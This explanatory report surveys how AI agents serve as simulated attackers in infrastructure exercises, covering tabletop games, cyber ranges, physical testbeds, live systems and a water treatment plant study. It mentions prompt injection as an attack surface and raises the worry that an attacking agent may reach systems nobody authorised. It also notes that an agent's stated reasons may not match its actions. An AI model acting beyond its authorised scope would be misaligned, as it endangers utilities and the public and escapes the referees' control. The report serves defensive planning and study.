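# Using AI agents as simulated adversaries in national infrastructure penetration exercises

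## What an infrastructure attack exercise is and where an AI agent fits

An infrastructure attack exercise is an authorised rehearsal of a cyberattack on something a country depends on, such as a power grid, a water works or a hospital. One group tries to break in and another defends. The system's owner learns what a real intruder could have done and whether anyone would have noticed in time. Governments and military alliances run these exercises, as do the companies and municipal utilities that operate the equipment. The attackers have mostly been human specialists, sometimes with scripts that replay a known attack. Some organisers now give part of the attacker's work to AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a goal over many steps by using software tools and reading the results.

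### What the owner wants to find out

People use the word "exercise" loosely for several activities, and the differences matter when somebody later reports a result.

The simplest test is a vulnerability scan, in which software checks an organisation's computers for known flaws and bad settings and lists what it finds. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, runs such scans for American governments and infrastructure operators. According to CISA's *Cyber Services Fact Sheet*, the scans are ongoing and cover internet-facing systems. The owner learns of possible weaknesses, but not whether an intruder could exploit them.

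A penetration tester checks whether a weakness is real by trying to exploit it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the technical guidance in this field, classes scanning with the techniques for finding targets and potential weaknesses, and penetration testing with the techniques for confirming that a weakness exists (NIST, 2008). Testers usually look for a route an attacker could take rather than a single weakness. CISA's *Reducing the Risk of a Successful Cyber Attack* describes the purpose of a remote penetration test as to "identify and validate exploitable pathways".

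A red-team assessment tests an organization's defenders. The testers act as real intruders would, and the owner watches whether the security staff detect them and how the staff respond. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, CISA's account of an assessment that an infrastructure operator requested, describes it as a test of detection and response. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, tells its staff that finding vulnerabilities is not the main focus of a red-team engagement, though it sets deadlines for fixing any that turn up. An owner can therefore be pleased with the result even if the red team gets in. For example, CISA's testers gained a foothold at a water facility, but the facility quickly shut them out, as Starks (2026) reported in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*.

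In adversary emulation, a team reproduces the known behaviour of one particular group or attack to test the defences against it, whereas a red team may use whatever works. *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, by the AI company Anthropic, notes that emulation lets the owner change a defence, run the same attack again and see whether the change worked.

National and multinational exercises are broader and test whether institutions can cope together. The best known is Locked Shields, which the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn has organised every year since 2010. According to CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026), the 2026 edition involved more than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations. They formed 16 teams and had two days to protect the infrastructure of Berylia, an invented ally,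 against about 8,000 attacks on power grids, 5G networks, satellite systems and other targets. The teams also had to deal with public communication, international law and decisions at national level. The exercise shows organisers whether lawyers, spokespeople and engineers can coordinate under time pressure, but it can't uncover flaws in a real power company's network because it doesn't include one.

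A news report that an AI agent "hacked a water plant" could refer to almost any of these, and would mean something different in each case.

### Red, blue and white teams

In these exercises, a red team attacks and a blue team defends. The team names come from military war games. According to NIST's *blue team* entry, taken from a US government glossary, the defenders typically face real or simulated attacks over a significant period, in a representative operational setting, and under rules that a neutral group helps to set and monitor.

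That neutral group is the white team. According to NIST's *White Team* entry, the team's members enforce the rules, score the teams, answer questions and make sure that the exercise does not disrupt the defender's real work. They also help to write the rules of engagement beforehand and normally draw the lessons afterwards. NIST also records a narrower use of the term for the few people inside an organisation who know about an unannounced red-team test. The blue team in such a test may believe that it faces a criminal, while the white team must make sure that the testers stay within scope, meaning the systems, actions and times that the authorisation covers.

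An AI agent playing the attacker is part of the red team, but it also changes the job of the white team, which referees the exercise. Referees can phone a human red team and tell it to stop, but an AI agent may issue commands faster than anyone can read them. The referees therefore need another way to stop it, and they have to arrange this before the exercise starts.

### Office networks and the machinery

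A water works has two kinds of computing. Information technology (IT) holds email, customer bills and personnel records. An intruder there can steal data or lock staff out of it, but the water keeps flowing. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that run physical processes. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes the general pattern of OT systems, which is easiest to follow with an example of one storage tank and one pump.

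A sensor measures the water level in the tank and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. The PLC compares the reading with a set point, the level that the staff want. If the level is too low, the PLC starts the pump, the level rises, and the sensor's next reading reflects the change. NIST calls this a control loop. Such loops run continuously, with cycles lasting from milliseconds to minutes, and no person takes part in each cycle. The operator watches on a screen called the human-machine interface (HMI), which shows the current and past state of the process and lets the operator change the set point. CISA (2024) describes the HMI as a dashboard for operational technology. In a real water system, the tanks and pumping stations may be many kilometres apart, and a central control room collects their readings and sends commands back.

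An intruder who can interfere with the loop can therefore change what comes out of people's taps. This happened in 2026, when hackers affected the water pressure in some American towns (Sabin, 2026, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*). NIST advises separating the office and plant networks with a buffer network and firewalls, so that no traffic passes directly between them, and using separate log-ins for each. Much of an infrastructure exercise tests whether that separation holds. In the assessment CISA published in 2024, the red team compromised both an HMI and a domain controller, the server that manages log-ins across a network.

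NIST wants an OT system to degrade gracefully, from full automation to a mode in which operators do more, and finally to manual operation. By this standard, a water works that loses its screens but keeps pumping has had a good outcome. This fits NIST's definition of a *red team exercise*, in which mock attackers try to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. The mission of a water works is to supply safe water, so an attacker who reads all the office email has not by doing so compromised that mission.

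### What an AI agent is, and the jobs it can take

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States issued joint guidance on AI agents in 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) defines these agents as systems that rely on an AI model to interpret and reason about a situation. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* describes them as systems that "autonomously reason, plan, make decisions and take actions".

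A language model alone only produces text. It becomes an agent when it is connected to a scaffold (sometimes called a harness), which is software that gives the model a goal, instructions and a list of tools. A tool can be anything from a file editor to a program that sends commands to another computer. When the model requests a tool, the scaffold carries out the request and returns the result to the model as new text. This repeats until the model reaches the goal, gives up or hits a set limit. A summary of government guidance by the law firm Reed Smith also lists permissions, outside data sources and memory as parts of an agent. Permissions matter most to an exercise owner because they determine what the agent can access, whatever text the model produces.

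An agent may stop short of its goal because it gets stuck, makes a mistake or runs out of its token budget. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and the budget caps how many it may use in one attempt. A larger budget allows more steps but costs more money. The result "the AI failed to break in" is therefore incomplete, because the same model might have succeeded with better tools or ten times the budget. A reader needs to know the scaffold and the budget before concluding much about the defences.

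A script runs steps that a person wrote in advance, while an agent chooses each step based on the result of the last one. This lets the agent recover from a dead end, but it also means nobody has a complete list of its actions until it finishes.

Such a system can take one of three jobs on the red side. It can plan, proposing a route through the network for people to approve or reject. The nearest public trial is Crossed Swords 2025, a CCDCOE exercise with about 240 participants from 40 nations, in which military staff planned cyber operations first without AI and then with it. The organisers ran openly available models on a modest server of their own and gave them the scenario and NATO's planning doctrine. Dall and Hladky (2025), who directed the exercise, reported in *Exercise Crossed Swords* that the models produced in seconds results that would have taken hours to compile, but that checking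 them for errors and gaps took expertise. They called the trial initial experimentation and gave no scores for the two sets of plans. The models were also used more like assistants than agents, because the staff put questions to them and did the rest themselves.

The agent can also issue the attack commands itself. Anthropic's Claude did this at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, where it rebuilt an attack on a model water treatment plant. The researchers estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks.

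An AI agent can also assist a human red team that stays in charge and delegates tasks, such as reading the manual of an unfamiliar controller or sorting through scan results. Military exercises seem to be moving toward this arrangement. Kovacs (2026) reported in *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* that the 2026 edition added agents to its offensive training. Tucker (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO operators built and deployed agents in an exercise that November with OpenAI's help.

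In practice the jobs overlap, and the human contribution is easy to overlook. If a specialist handles the one hard step of an attack, the exercise is not evidence that an attacker with the same agent but no specialist could carry it out.

### Why exercise owners are interested

Few people understand industrial systems well enough to attack or defend them. NIST recommends that a plant's security team include at least an IT specialist, a control engineer, a control system operator, a network security expert, a manager and someone from physical security. Many small operators have no such team. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Louis Eichenbaum of the security firm ColorTokens described rural hospitals and water utilities with a handful of IT staff and nobody watching alerts overnight. Harry Thomas of Frenos, another security firm, described a hypothetical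 worker at a small utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and must work out what to disconnect without cutting off the water. Both work for companies that sell security products, so their accounts should be treated with some skepticism, but they are hard to dispute.

Human red teams are also scarce. CISA offers its assessments for free, but according to its fact sheet, availability is limited and the agency manages a queue so that no sector takes a disproportionate share. In 2025 it ended red-team contracts, citing efficiency and duplication. Alice Fakir of IBM called the decision a shame and said that red teaming should be "an ongoing practice" (FedTech, 2025). Scanning doesn't have this bottleneck because software does it. CISA used to start a scan within about a week of receiving the forms. The hope is that AI agents could make a penetration test or an emulated attack nearly as easy to order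 as a scan. This is only partly plausible, because an agent saves the attacker's labour but the exercise still needs referees, lawyers and engineers who know the plant.

The most pressing reason is that real attackers have started to use the same technology. On 30 November 2026, CISA warned that it had responded to numerous incidents in which intruders used AI-agent software, some of them at critical infrastructure organisations. The agency's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says that these tools let attackers work faster, against more organisations and along more paths at once, but do not change their techniques or the weaknesses they target. Security specialists told Sabin that AI also cuts the time and expertise an intruder needs to understand specialised industrial equipment.

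If that is right, an AI attacker mainly adds speed to an exercise. A blue team that comfortably handles a human red team over two weeks may not cope when the same moves come in one night. Consistent with this, CISA urges organisations to rehearse their response to AI-driven intrusions and to name in advance who may carry out containment measures the organisation has already approved and tested.

There are, however, two worries. The first is that the agent, because it picks its own next step, may reach a system that nobody authorised it to touch, and in a water works that system may be running a pump. US agencies addressed the general problem in October 2026 with voluntary guidance urging developers to strengthen the isolated environments in which they test their most capable models, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*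 (2026).

The other worry is that the exercise will mislead the owner. Kathy Hsu argued in FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) that a completed assessment cannot establish whether today's defences and response procedures will work together. That is true of any exercise, but an AI attacker adds ways to go wrong. The agent may fail because of a quirk in the simulated plant, leaving the owner falsely confident. Or it may succeed because the simulation was easier than the real plant, leading the owner to spend a year's budget on a weakness no intruder could have reached.

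## Choosing the setting: tabletop game, cyber range, physical testbed or live system

How easily an exercise can mislead its owner depends a good deal on its setting. Organisers can choose from four. In a tabletop game, people talk through an attack without touching a real network. A cyber range is an isolated network built for teams to attack and defend. A physical testbed adds real controllers, and sometimes a working scale model of a plant. A live system is the owner's own network and machinery, which the public depends on during the exercise.

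Realism and cost generally rise from tabletop games to cyber ranges, physical testbeds and live systems. The big national exercises usually mix settings. Their organisers also use "AI" loosely, to describe programs that helped plan the attacks, advised the human attackers or attacked by themselves. The defenders face an AI attacker only in the last case, which is the rarest in the public record.

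### Tabletop games

A tabletop game needs a scenario, rules and people who will spend a day making decisions. A human expert normally plays the enemy, but in July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, gave that part to an AI agent.

CSIS's *Red Kraken* is the organisers' account of a game they ran for members of two US House committees, one on homeland security and the other on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. A bipartisan group played the US government, and an AI agent, also called Red Kraken, played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario began in summer 2027 with Chinese forces effectively quarantining Taiwan. US intelligence had detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that the US military would need to send help.

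Each side had a limited number of game pieces, called tokens, to spread over ten "attack surfaces". Five surfaces were traditional targets: ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five concerned the AI systems that increasingly help run transport, and included false sensor readings, stolen log-ins and prompt injection (putting instructions to an AI model in the material it reads). A side won a surface if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

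In the first of three moves, the Americans spread their defences widely, and Red Kraken concentrated on the West Coast ports, causing three to five days of disruption while trains and planes kept running. Next the Americans protected the main transport hubs. Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with the logistics software and IT services that connect shippers, carriers and terminals. In the last move it attacked undefended AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo, corrupting the information that people use to decide where cargo goes.

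CSIS concluded that an adaptive agent made the game more realistic and showed how effective a trained agent can be at mimicking Beijing. The game supports the first claim better than the second. Game theorists call a contest like this a Colonel Blotto game, in which two sides divide their forces over several battlefields and whoever has more on a battlefield takes it. Normally both sides choose at the same time, but Red Kraken was already responding to the American defences in the first move, so it seems to have seen them before it chose.

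That is a large advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that each side has 30 tokens. If the defender puts three on each of ten surfaces, the attacker can put six on each of five surfaces and win all five. If the defender instead puts six on each of five surfaces, the attacker wins the five empty ones with 15 tokens and has 15 left. Under these rules, almost any competent player who moves second will look adaptive and will find the undefended surfaces, because winning depends on finding them.

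The resemblance to Beijing is also partly built in, because an agent trained on records of Chinese operations ought to produce similar moves. CSIS noted that the attack on the ports recalled Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that had gained lasting access to American infrastructure. A better test would be to hide some real operations from the agent and see whether it predicts them, or to have experts on China play the same part and compare their moves with the agent's.

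Still, the game did what tabletops are good at. It put legislators in a position where they had protected the ports and forgotten the software that tells the ports what to load. An AI opponent has a practical advantage here over a human one, which is that it can play again tomorrow at little cost. CSIS wants future games to vary the warning time, the order of attacks and the degree of cooperation from companies, and that takes many runs. (It also recommends that Congress test draft bills against such agents and work with think tanks like CSIS, so it has an interest in the answer.)

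A tabletop game cannot show whether an attack would work. Red Kraken never broke into anything. The three to five days of disruption came from the game, so a port authority shouldn't plan its staffing around that figure.

### Cyber ranges

On a cyber range, the attacker has to actually break in. A range is mostly software. Organisers connect virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on shared hardware, into something that resembles an organisation's network. An AI agent can do most of what it could do on a real office network, and its attacks can fail. Organisers can also wipe the range and start again, which matters because an agent that chooses its own steps may behave differently on every run. The UK's AI Security Institute measures AI models on ranges for much the same reason.

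Ranges can be very large. Defence Cyber Marvel, the British military's main cyber exercise, brought together more than 2,500 people from 29 countries in February 2026. They faced simulated attacks on critical infrastructure, government networks and private companies, according to the Singapore Ministry of Defence's *Singapore’s Digital and Intelligence Service Participates in Multilateral Cyber Defence Exercise* (2026). Up to 40 teams defended more than 5,000 virtual systems over five days, Garside reported in *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026*. Garside works for Elastic, which supplied the defenders' security software and the exercise's AI service.

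The red teams had their own AI agent, REDRock, which could search their playbooks, the manual for their attack software and a list of known weaknesses in the range. Garside likened it to "an extremely well-briefed operations officer". The human operators asked it questions and then carried out the attacks themselves, so in the terms used above, the AI advised the attackers. It is unclear how much they used it, because Garside's totals (2,797 conversations and 785 million tokens) cover attackers, defenders and referees together. The underlying model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about a year old by then, so the exercise is also little evidence of what the best models of 2026 would have added.

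Two features of this range helped the red teams. They had a list of the target's weaknesses, which a real intruder would not have. The organisers also ran the defenders' security software below full strength until late in the week, because at full strength it would have caught most of the attackers' tools and left the defenders with little to practise on. When the organisers finally allowed teams to use all of it, the red teams complained in the chat channels about the access they had lost. Limiting the software is a sensible way to train people, but it means that the red teams' success rate is not a valid estimate of how often such attacks succeed against a network whose owner has left the protection on.

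A range is also limited to what its builders thought to include. Real networks accumulate forgotten computers, contractors' laptops and old temporary connections, and many real intrusions go through them. Building a more detailed range helps only if the builders know about these weak points, and in that case the owner could simply remove them.

A cyber range replaces pumps and turbines with software but still needs many people. Defence Cyber Marvel had more than 600 at its control centre in Singapore, and Elastic's staff alone handled 125 requests for help. Once the range exists, an extra run with an AI attacker costs little more than the computing. I expect this is the main reason organisers who want many AI attackers choose a range.

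### Singapore's move from AI planners to AI attackers

Singapore's Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise (CIDeX), which combines a range and a testbed, is a useful case because AI's role in it has changed from year to year. In the first edition, in November 2022, 55 defenders had to protect a water treatment plant, a water distribution plant and a power grid system for two days, according to MINDEF's *Digital and Intelligence Service takes part in first cyber defence exercise*. The human attackers came from the armed forces and the country's Cyber Security Agency.

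The fourth CIDeX, held from 11 to 14 November 2025, had more than 250 participants from the two organising agencies and 33 other organisations. For the first time, they covered all 11 sectors that Singapore treats as critical, such as water, energy, healthcare and the media. The scenarios included compromising a 5G network and disrupting power supply and rail operations.

People associate this edition with "AI-designed" attacks. The phrase comes from SUTD's *Cyber-Defence Exercise Incorporates Real Combat Intelligence for Realistic Training* (2025), a university's translated summary of a newspaper report, which refers to "AI-designed attack paths". The ministry's own wording is weaker. According to MINDEF's *AI-Enabled Capabilities and Collaboration with Industry Elevate Defence of Critical Infrastructure* (2025), an AI tool suggested attack pathways, and a planning and control team built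 on and refined them. The same team, made up of staff from six government agencies, then launched the attacks. MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the armed forces' cyber test centre developed the tool.

So in 2025 AI helped write the script and people carried it out. The accounts leave out how much of the AI's draft the planners kept. They may have kept most of it, or they may have rejected nine suggestions in ten and used the tenth because they would have thought of it anyway. An owner who wants to know whether AI finds routes that human planners miss would need that figure, and planners could easily collect it by listing the AI's suggestions and marking which ones they used and which were new to them.

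Kong (2026), in *Annual Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise features AI cyberthreats for the first time*, reported that Singapore's defenders in the 2026 edition faced hundreds of AI agents that were "capable of taking control" of a mock network in a matter of hours. The defenders also had AI tools to help them prepare. The "first time" in the headline is consistent with AI not having carried out the attacks in 2025.

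If people did little to steer those agents, this is the most ambitious use of AI attackers in any of the national exercises described here. However, the summary of Kong's report leaves the important details open. "Capable of" may describe what the agents did against the defenders or what they had done earlier against an undefended network, which would be a very different achievement. It is also unclear which models the organisers used and whether the agents attacked the industrial testbeds or only the office side.

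The number of attacking agents in an exercise can be misleading, because hundreds of copies of one model with the same instructions may all try the same way in. If they don't share information, a hundred of them may be closer to one attacker trying a hundred times than to a hundred attackers. Defending agents duplicated work in a similar way at a rehearsal for Locked Shields in March 2026, where Pihelgas, of the software company Dynatrace, took part with a research team testing AI agents for defence. Several computers had the same vulnerability, and each agent found it independently, at a slightly different stage. They could have found it much sooner by sharing what they knew.

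Singapore is building more capacity for this. The first phase of a new military digital range was due to open in 2026. According to the ministry's fact sheet, the upgraded test centre will be able to simulate more sophisticated scenarios at scale with AI assistance and connect with partners overseas.

### Physical testbeds

In a cyber range version of the storage tank and pump from the previous section, the tank is a number in a program that changes the way the programmer expected the water to behave. On a testbed, a real PLC reads a real signal and switches something on. If an intruder sends the PLC a command that its manufacturer never anticipated, the exercise shows how the device actually responds. Owners pay for testbeds to see this, because the faults that matter most are often ones that nobody would have thought to program into a simulation.

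Organisers have to pay for a lot to stage a whole attack. Tim Conway of the SANS Institute, a security training company, explained the problem at a briefing that DefenseScoop covered in *Latest Guard-led Cyber Shield exercise is focused on protecting the power sector* (2026). The organisers need an office network where the attacker can first get in, the systems that link it to the plant, and the devices that control the physical process. If any of these is missing, the attack has to start halfway, and the exercise can't show whether an intruder would have got that far.

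SANS Institute (2026) built such an environment for Locked Shields in April 2026. It had nearly 70 physical pieces of industrial control equipment, including PLCs, operator screens and workstations, along with 100 virtual machines. Sixteen teams each had to keep an energy provider running under attack, which meant spotting intruders, generating power and keeping the office and plant networks in contact. When they made a mistake, they could watch turbines slow down and breakers open.

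The publicity somewhat overstates the physical stakes. Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* describes decisions with an immediate physical impact on a national-scale power grid, and a reader could easily conclude that real electricity supplies were at risk. The exercise used real controllers with a simulated grid, which is appropriate for an exercise, and SANS's own subtitle includes the phrase "national scale grid simulation".

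Locked Shields is probably the best-known exercise, and SecurityWeek reported that it has grown from 60 people and four nations in 2010. It has no clear public record of an AI attacker. CCDCOE said that its partners enabled the integration of AI "across key components of the exercise" but didn't specify the attacking side. *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (Rozouvan, 2026) quoted a CCDCOE representative who called language models "a massive force multiplier" for both offence and defence. That suggests that the human red team had AI help, but it doesn't establish that an agent attacked anyone by itself. The 8,000 attacks, about 500 per team in two days, don't establish it either, because they probably took a lot of automation but ordinary scripts can provide that.

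The detailed public accounts of AI at Locked Shields concern defence. The security company Alias Robotics, for example, ran its models on the defenders' own premises. *Military-Grade Sovereign AI*, the company's account of its own product, reports that the models supported more than 60 analysts, did some investigations in 15 to 30 minutes that usually take a senior analyst two to four hours, and helped to restore a fully compromised cloud environment in 14 minutes. The company also stressed that people oversaw every action. CCDCOE's smaller exercise, Crossed Swords, is a better example of a documented use of agents on the attacking side.

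The US National Guard held Cyber Shield 2026 in Little Rock, Arkansas, from 12 to 25 July, with more than 1,000 participants from 44 states and territories and 23 international partners. The exercise concentrated on the power sector and was the first edition to integrate physical equipment fully with the simulated grid. Earlier editions had kept the equipment as a separate attraction. Lieutenant Colonel Seth Barun, the officer in charge, told DefenseScoop that AI was part of the exercise "to a certain extent". He said it was a small part and would probably be a bigger one in 2027, but declined to give further details. The red team consisted of people who copied real-world attacks, and it is unknown whether AI helped them.

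Barun also explained why the results shouldn't be treated as a measure of the Guard's readiness. Cyber Shield is meant for learning rather than validation. Barun puts North Carolina's experts on the red team and its newer people on the blue team so that the beginners learn. If an AI agent joined that red team and the blue team lost, the loss would mostly reflect the difference in experience between the teams. The useful product is the report each team receives within 30 days, listing its strengths and weaknesses. The assessors who write those reports spend the first week of the two-week exercise learning how to assess. A serious exercise needs that labour too, and an AI attacker doesn't reduce it.

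AI attackers also suit testbeds less well than ranges. An organiser can copy a virtual network a hundred times and run a hundred agents at once, but a testbed usually has only one model water plant, its tanks take time to fill, and someone has to restore it by hand after a bad run. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's trial, in which Claude rebuilt an attack on a model water treatment plant, shows that agents can work in this setting. But an owner who wants to know how often an agent succeeds will get far fewer attempts for the money than on a range. A reasonable compromise is to run many attempts on a range and then repeat the few successful ones on real equipment.

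Even a good physical testbed is modelled on another operator's plant or on a tidier version of one's own. It can show what a particular controller does when an intruder changes its settings, but not whether an intruder could reach that controller in a real pumping station where a contractor rewired the cabinet years ago.

### Hospitals

Hospitals don't fit these settings well, because much of what an attack disrupts is the work of doctors and nurses. In the water works, software controls a pump and a sensor measures the result, but in a hospital a nurse also looks at the patient and may decide that a monitor's reading is wrong. A simulation that leaves out the nurse will exaggerate some dangers and miss others, such as the hours that staff lose when they can't look up a patient's allergies.

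A simulated hospital network would need at least the patient record system, the store of scans, the laboratory systems and the log-ins that staff share across wards. These are all ordinary IT, so a cyber range can reproduce them, and an AI attacker could do there what it does on any office network. The medical devices are harder to reproduce, because hospitals keep infusion pumps and scanners for many years and a range builder can't simply download a copy of one.

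In May 2024 the US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) announced its UPGRADE programme, with more than $50 million. Part of the programme is to build digital twins, or detailed software copies, of hospital equipment. Software would search the copies for flaws and test fixes on them, so that a hospital could find out whether a patch breaks a machine without taking it away from patients. The copies would also suit an attack exercise, because an AI agent could damage them repeatedly. Like any simulation, though, a digital twin reproduces only the faults that its makers captured, and a real device may fail in ways that depend on its hardware, its age or the other machines on the ward.

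National exercises have started to include the health sector. SingHealth, which runs public hospitals in Singapore, took part in CIDeX 2025. However, the scenarios MINDEF named were about 5G, power and rail, so SingHealth's participation is weak evidence that the exercise simulated attacks on hospitals. Hospital security staff can still learn plenty from defending a network in such an exercise.

A small hospital should probably start with a tabletop game. Its hardest problems in an attack are decisions, such as when to turn ambulances away and how long the wards can work on paper, and staff can practise these without simulated equipment. An AI opponent that adapts to their answers might make the discussion harder to rehearse, but the exercise would not test whether the hospital's network is secure.

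### Live systems

Only a test on the owner's own network can find a forgotten computer or a contractor's connection. CISA's assessments of infrastructure operators are tests of this kind, including the one at the water facility where staff quickly shut the testers out. The defenders there were working their usual shift with their usual tools, so the result is evidence about the facility itself, which no result from Locked Shields could be.

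A live test can also be cheaper than a range because the network already exists. But it carries more risk and needs more supervision, and using an AI agent increases both. The reasons bear on whether to test live plants and hospitals at all.

China's Ministry of Public Security has run an annual national exercise since 2016, usually called Huwang ("protect the network"), in which approved teams attack the working networks of government bodies, state-owned companies and other large organisations while those organisations defend them. It is unclear how much the attacking teams now rely on AI agents, but the exercise shows that a government with enough authority over both the attackers and the targets can organise live attacks on many organisations at once.

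The live system is the most realistic setting for most purposes, but it usually cannot show whether an attack would cause physical damage. Testers who have permission to reach a pump's controls rarely have permission to run the pump dry, so they stop before causing damage and report that they could have continued. Whether they could have depends on the safety devices, the operators and the physics of the pump. The owner has to find that out on a testbed, where breaking the pump is allowed.

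## Choosing the adversary: script, trained agent or language-model agent

Organisers who don't want to rely entirely on a human red team can use three kinds of automated attacker. A script works through actions that somebody wrote beforehand. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has learned which actions tend to work from many practice attacks on a simulated network. A language-model agent reads the results so far and writes the next command itself. People call all three "automated red teaming", but each suits a different question about the defences.

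### Scripts

The best-known tool for scripted attacks is Caldera, free software from MITRE. MITRE is a US non-profit that also maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques real attackers use. Caldera puts small programs on the target machines, and a central server sends them instructions. *CALDERA* (Alford, Lawrence and Kouremetis, 2022) described a library of nearly a thousand actions. By 2025 it had grown to more than 1,700, nearly all of them things an intruder does after getting in (Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze, 2025, *Bounty Hunter*).

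Caldera's planner picks the next action. The default planner works through a list. MITRE's *How to Build Planners* recommends a fixed order if that is enough, and anyone who wants different logic has to program it. One more elaborate planner lets the user assign points to valuable actions, such as stealing a sensitive file, and looks ahead for the highest-scoring sequence. Caldera can therefore do more than replay a recording, but it chooses only among actions somebody has coded, by rules somebody wrote, and repeated runs generally produce the same sequence.

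A script repeats the same attack each time, which suits many exercises because an owner who changes a defence wants to test it against the same attack. *CALDERA*, a MITRE presentation (Miller, 2017), lists repeatability as a requirement of good adversary emulation. A script's actions are also easy to explain afterwards, because a person chose each one or the rule that picked it.

Scripts adapt badly, though. A script that relies on a server the utility replaced last month may fail at that point, and the owner learns very little about what an intruder would have done next. Alford and colleagues point to a similar weakness when defenders plant decoys such as fake log-ins. Caldera's simple planners would keep trying the fakes until none were left, which makes the planners a poor stand-in for a human attacker.

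Defenders also learn a scripted attack when it is repeated. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues argue that a training exercise needs attacks that vary between sessions, while a comparison of two security products needs an identical attack for each. Their add-on for Caldera provides both by choosing actions partly at random, with the odds weighted towards valuable ones. The user can also set how stealthy the attacker is. The add-on contains no language model, so an owner who only wants some variety doesn't need one.

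### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually learns to favour the actions that led to higher totals. To simulate an attack, researchers define the possible situations (such as which machines the attacker controls), the available actions, how each action changes the situation, and the rewards. If every action loses the agent one point and reaching the plant's control server earns 100, a route of 12 actions scores 88 and a route of 30 scores 70, so with enough practice the agent settles on the shorter one. After training, it picks the action that training rated highest for the current situation.

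Training an agent takes many practice attacks, so researchers run them in a simulation. A common choice is CyberBattleSim, which Microsoft released in 2021. It represents a network as connected machines with listed weaknesses, and the attacker exploits a weakness by selecting it, without attacking real software.

Large networks make the learning much harder. If each of 20 machines is either compromised or not, there are about a million possible situations, and 40 machines give about a trillion. Li, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Research on dual-agent collaborative penetration testing method based on DPPO*, divided the work between two agents, one to choose the target machine and the other to choose how to attack it. In simulated networks built with CyberBattleSim, the pair reached the key machines in fewer steps than standard single-agent methods, and its results fluctuated less. They tested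 the pair only on static networks, where no defender responds, and left live defences and real networks for later work.

That is a serious gap for an exercise owner. Alford and colleagues note that simulations of this type replace time with turns. In a real network, the result of an action may come back late, and a defender may act in the meantime. A blue team mostly wants to know whether it would have noticed an attack soon enough, which a turn-based simulation can't test.

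Trained agents are also the hardest of these attackers to explain. The log records which action the agent chose and how highly it rated that action, but the rating comes from thousands of practice rounds and doesn't give engineers a reason they could check. An agent's behavior is fairly repeatable if nobody retrains it and the simulation stays the same. The agent adapts to situations like those in its training but may do badly with a type of machine it has never encountered.

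Attackers of this kind are probably most useful at the design stage. A utility considering five ways to divide up its network could run thousands of simulated attacks on each and see which layout takes the most steps to cross. The ranking would be more believable than the step counts. The national exercises described earlier do not appear to have used such attackers.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent can respond to situations nobody anticipated because it doesn't follow a fixed list of moves. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) treats this as the main difference from earlier automation, which adapted only when a person updated its rules.

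A language-model agent is also the least repeatable attacker. Its output is partly random, and a small difference early on can lead it to take a different route. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave each model ten attempts at a simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack path. Two of the most capable models completed the path in six and seven of their attempts, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed it once.

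A single attempt could badly mislead the owner who pays for it. A model that succeeds seven times in ten will fail that attempt 30% of the time. If it succeeds one time in ten, even ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

After the run, the owner has a record of the tools the agent used and the commands it ran. The agent may also have written down its reasons, which are easier to read than a trained agent's ratings. But those reasons are also text the model generated, and they may not be what produced the action.

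Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues also warn that language models invent things, may have outdated knowledge of vulnerabilities, and may favour crude methods such as guessing passwords by brute force. That bias matters in an exercise because a noisy attacker makes the blue team look more alert than it is. They wrote in December 2025 that these agents generally struggle to plan many steps ahead, but within months models were completing all 32 steps on that corporate network, although nobody was defending it.

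These agents suit an owner who wants to know what an adaptable intruder could do with the network as it stands. They also suit a defender who has read about a recent attack elsewhere and wants to try it on their own network. The best-known infrastructure study tested this second use.

### The water treatment study

For the study, a team at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) led by the data scientist Loc Truong built ALOHA (Agentic LLMs for Offensive Heuristic Automation), a scaffold around Anthropic's Claude. In summer 2025 the team used it with Claude Sonnet 4 to attack a simulated water treatment plant, a cyber-physical model that PNNL operates for CISA.

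After an attack, other defenders usually receive a written description, and someone has to rebuild the attack before they can test their own systems against it. According to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), this work can take programmers weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, because they have to find the right tools among hundreds and fix errors by hand.

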